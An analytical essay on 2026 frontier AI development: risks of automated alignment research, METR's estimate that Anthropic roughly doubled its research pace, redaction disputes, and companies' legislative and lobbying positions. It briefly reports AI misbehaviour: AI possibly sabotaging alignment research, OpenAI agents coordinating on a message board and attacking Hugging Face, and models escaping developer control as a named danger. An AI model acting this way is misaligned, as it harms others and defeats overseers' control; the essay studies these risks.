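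*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how this approach could go wrong on problems that are harder to measure. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The AI might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a solution, in which case the developer would at least know it had failed. The paper focuses more on errors that neither people nor AI notice. Much alignment research is "fuzzy", meaning that nobody can easily check whether an answer is right, so an automated programme could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment and leave the developer falsely confident that it had succeeded.

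Small chances of an undetected serious error would add up over generations of AI systems. If each generation had an independent 5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one over ten generations would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The 5% figure is invented, and later generations might catch earlier mistakes or inherit them.

The two papers are compatible, since automated researchers may be very good at repairing faults that developers can measure but unreliable at finding the ones they can't. Developers should be especially careful because quick success with the measurable faults could easily make them too confident about the rest.

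### How fast Anthropic is moving

Developers also need enough time to make repairs before the next model arrives. METR's report of 5 November 2026 gives the most detailed outside account of how quickly that time is shrinking at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's list of what they could see, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

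The main public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

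METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its researchers disagreed, though most accepted the estimate of two.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause Anthropic's current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. If that figure is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

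In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. If AI makes someone 12 times faster at half of her work and doesn't help with the other half, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the time it used to, so she is less than twice as fast overall.

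The estimate of two could also be too high. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

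It also isn't clear that other companies are accelerating as much. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI later published research with richer data than METR could release, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. OpenAI's staff still found AI very useful, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

Even so, METR's result surprised people who work on AI risk. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, some of the critics were also underestimating the pace.

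### What Anthropic told the public

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A twofold speedup is part of the threshold in the company's safety policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

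METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public document should not have left out that uncertainty, because an early warning is only useful if people hear it early.

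By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) goes much further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She took no part in her colleagues' assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Her conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and a company that doubles its speed once may not be able to do it again.

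METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But it wasn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

### The dispute over the redactions

Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the obstacles. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and it acknowledges that with the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

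Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

His argument about a roadmap makes sense. If AI is dangerous partly because it is advancing too quickly, publishing instructions for advancing faster would make people less safe. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular deletion.

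Critics from opposite sides want to see more evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and reports that Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Someone other than METR could then examine the evidence without competitors seeing it, provided nobody leaked it.

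Some critics also question METR's independence, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation for this work. One of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. METR doesn't take money from AI companies, and none of its staff owned Anthropic shares at the time. The result was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down while the company sped up.

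### Whether repairs can keep up

The 2026 incidents give a rough idea of how long it takes to learn from a failure. OpenAI's agents left their first message in May and attacked Hugging Face two months later. Anthropic took about three months to discover and disclose its first breach. It released three new models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If a fault takes three months to notice, it could be in the next two models by the time anyone starts to fix it.

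Both companies have since improved their monitoring, and OpenAI's alert in September came within 15 minutes. Developers can therefore find a known kind of fault very quickly, but understanding an unfamiliar one takes longer, as the Comet engineers found.

AI can help with repairs too, so a faster pace of development makes safety work fall behind only if AI speeds up repairs less than everything else. Suppose a repair takes eight weeks, half of it measurable work that AI can do 12 times faster and half human judgement about what went wrong. With AI's help, the repair takes about four and a third weeks. If the gap between new models has meanwhile shrunk from eight weeks to four, a developer that was just keeping up is now falling behind, even though it repairs faults almost twice as fast.

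Developers with less time can run more tests at once, which lowers the 3/*n* bound but helps less with faults that develop slowly. The agents' message board grew over weeks of use, and a developer that tests each model for only a few days might never see something like it, no matter how many copies it runs.

A slower pace would therefore help developers learn from the failures they can observe, but they still couldn't learn from a weak system how it would behave if it were strong enough to win. To learn that, they would have to spend the extra time on methods that don't depend on observing a failure, such as interpretability, and check that those methods find faults deliberately planted in a model.

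## What the companies have asked of lawmakers

A law could slow every company at once, giving developers more time to understand their systems. Developers' requests to lawmakers are therefore some evidence of how much danger they see, though companies with different beliefs can ask for the same thing. A company that opposes outside checks may trust its own safeguards, or it may only dislike the cost or drafting of a particular bill.

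The first big test was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require less, mainly that large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice, also from 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

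| Company and date | Measure | Position | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Opposed | Washington should set the rules; a state law could drive companies out of California | Newsom vetoed it |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | State AI laws in general | Asked for federal relief from them | A patchwork of laws would slow US companies competing with China | The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025 |
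| OpenAI, August 2025 | SB 53 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Avoiding duplicate rules | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | Asked for them | Frontier models need independent tests before release | No federal law yet |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Cautious support, after amendments | Benefits probably outweighed costs | Newsom vetoed it |
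| Anthropic, June 2025 | Federal ban on state AI laws | Opposed | It put no federal rules in their place | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 to early 2026 | SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 | Supported | Disclosure would show which risks needed stricter laws | All three passed |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | Proposed it | The risks had become clear | No federal law yet |
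| Google, July 2025 | EU code | Signed, with reservations | Wanted Europeans to have good AI tools, but feared delays | The code took effect |
| Meta, summer 2024 | SB 1047 | Opposed | It would discourage companies from publishing model weights | Newsom vetoed it |
| Meta, July 2025 | EU code | Refused to sign | Legal uncertainty, and demands beyond the AI Act | The code took effect without Meta |
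| xAI, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Musk supported it | Governments should regulate technology that could endanger the public | Newsom vetoed it |
| xAI, July 2025 | EU code | Signed only the safety chapter | The rest would harm innovation | The code took effect |

OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules to state ones, but it has gone from asking the federal government for relief to asking it for mandatory rules. xAI signed only the safety part of the code, which makes its position unusually easy to interpret. Meta's objection to SB 1047 could be about cost or about open models, so we can't infer from it how dangerous Meta thinks its systems are.

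California went further in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Waiting until the danger is visible

Amodei explained Anthropic's change of position in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and that a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked for disclosure first, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write stricter rules later.

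By June Amodei thought the evidence was there, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. He also wanted protections against political favouritism.

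This approach works only if the time between a visible danger and serious harm is longer than the time it takes to pass a law. If lawmakers need two years to act and a danger becomes obvious 18 months before it causes a disaster (both figures are invented), a company that waits for clear evidence before asking for a law will get it six months too late. Amodei knew that Congress was slow and worried that its early steps were at least a year behind the technology, but he still wrote that it was too soon for the tougher measures that more powerful systems might need.

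Five months later, in November, Amodei asked for some of them when he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These rules would apply while a company is building and testing a system, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

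### Anthropic's confidential draft

In October, Anthropic asked for something weaker in a confidential draft bill that it sent to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft, and *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" danger of doing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

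Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe, but "imminent" could be very hard to prove. If evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people within the next year, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths, yet a judge could reasonably decide that a 2% chance doesn't make the harm imminent.

The draft would also have overridden SB 53, a law that Anthropic says it helped to pass. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. That bill would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill has the same problem with "imminent" as the draft, but the secretary could act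 without first persuading a court. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Anthropic's draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law.

Anthropic has a fair reason to want a judge involved. It is fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply chain risk, so it may well fear that officials would block its models for political reasons. That fear doesn't explain why it wanted to override SB 53. After the leak, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team said the company would update that part and reconsider the thresholds.

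In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every AI regulation. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of these essays, strongly agreed on both points. The change could mean that the critics persuaded Anthropic, or that the company asks for more when the public is watching. A company's first private draft is probably better evidence of what it wants than the version it publishes after a leak.

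### One national law or fifty state ones

Technology companies have spent more than a year trying to get Washington to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. After the Senate rejected a proposed ban on such laws in July 2025, President Trump signed an order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

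CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The group's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about conflicting rules. In a debate covered by *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is a real nuisance, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk, and a company could support CCIA's position whether or not it thought its own systems were safe.

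xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the original law was mainly about discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending.

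The FRONTIER Act deals more directly with catastrophic risk. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in June that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, the company would make roughly as much progress in those three years as it would have made in six at the old rate.

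### Political committees and lobbyists

People at the companies also spend money to influence who writes the laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company back Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours lighter rules. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to push for stricter ones. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to it, on condition that none of the money went on elections. Meta started its own committees in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to AI.

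The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Arab48 (2026) reports. Much of the fight was over one New York congressional seat sought by Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Total spending for and against him reached $21.3 million. Before the general election, the networks' spending fell to about $8.5 million. By then AI money had become unpopular. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said they would be less inclined to support a candidate backed by AI committees.

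Brockman's donations are his own and don't necessarily reflect OpenAI's policy. He may also sincerely prefer one national law to many state ones. But he co-wrote the company's November statement that people must remain in control of AI, and that statement alone gives an incomplete idea of what he wants from lawmakers.

The companies are also spending more on lobbyists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, each set a company record between July and September 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier. The companies' own filings, however, add up to $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for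 Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI).

Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Different methods could make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with OpenAI's, but they can't explain how the same three figures add up to $7.5 million. The watchdog may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. A company's own total normally includes those fees already, so if the watchdog did add them, the lower figure is the better one.

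Both figures are small for the industry. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Google spent around $6.5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

The totals also don't show which side a company is on. Anthropic has set a record while publicly asking for binding rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told the watchdog that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The subjects listed in the filings are a little more helpful. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, and on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. It has a practical reason to want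 that protection, since in September four subscribers to AI services sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, claiming that the companies had broken the law by coordinating a slowdown.

### What Washington has done

Altman and Amodei asked for regulation and independent testing in September, but ABC News reported that Trump had little interest in either. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead.

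The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and have a committee of independent directors review the results. Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It could still improve practices at any signatory without an internal audit, which Stelling and colleagues found was missing from most companies' safety policies.

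According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to have the internal team and the outside auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the directors' committee meet by then.

Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force has told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Federal Trade Commission has been tougher, sending OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas about their security incidents and safeguards and demanding that Anthropic executives testify. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned against companies using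 safety worries to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

The November midterm elections changed what Congress might do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

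Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

Limits on exporting advanced chips to China have a better chance of passing soon. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill, and Amodei has endorsed three bills on the subject. This request suits Anthropic best, because the limits would hold back its Chinese rivals and require very little of Anthropic itself.

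### Requests that would cost a company something

Karpf accuses Anthropic of seeking only regulation that gives it an advantage, such as making everyone adopt tests it already runs. The accusation has some merit in the case of the disclosure laws. Anthropic had published a safety policy two years before SB 53 passed, so it gave up little by supporting the law.

The argument is less convincing when applied to small competitors. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a scale most start-ups never approach. The burden would fall on other large companies and on any newcomer trying to catch up with them.

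How much Amodei would expect liability to cost his company depends on how likely he thinks an accident is. If an accident would cost a company $100 billion and the company puts the chance at one in 10,000, accepting liability costs it $10 million on average. If it puts the chance at 1%, the average cost is $1 billion. A company that is very sure of its safeguards can therefore support liability while expecting to pay little. Amodei's position suggests that he is sincere, but it is not evidence that he doubts his company's safeguards.

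A waiting period, by contrast, costs the same however safe the model turns out to be. To use invented numbers again, if each day's delay cost a company $20 million in profit, a 75-day wait would cost $1.5 billion. A company that thought AI was harmless would have no reason to ask for this, so the proposal is good evidence that Amodei takes the danger seriously. But a law would delay his competitors equally and leave the gaps between them about the same, so the wait would cost Anthropic less than it appears to. Anthropic's own six-week delay to training is stronger evidence, because no rival had to match it.

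Even when a developer asks for rules that would burden it, the request doesn't show whose systems it is worried about, because a developer that fears only its rivals' systems would ask for the same tests and waiting periods as one that doubts its own.
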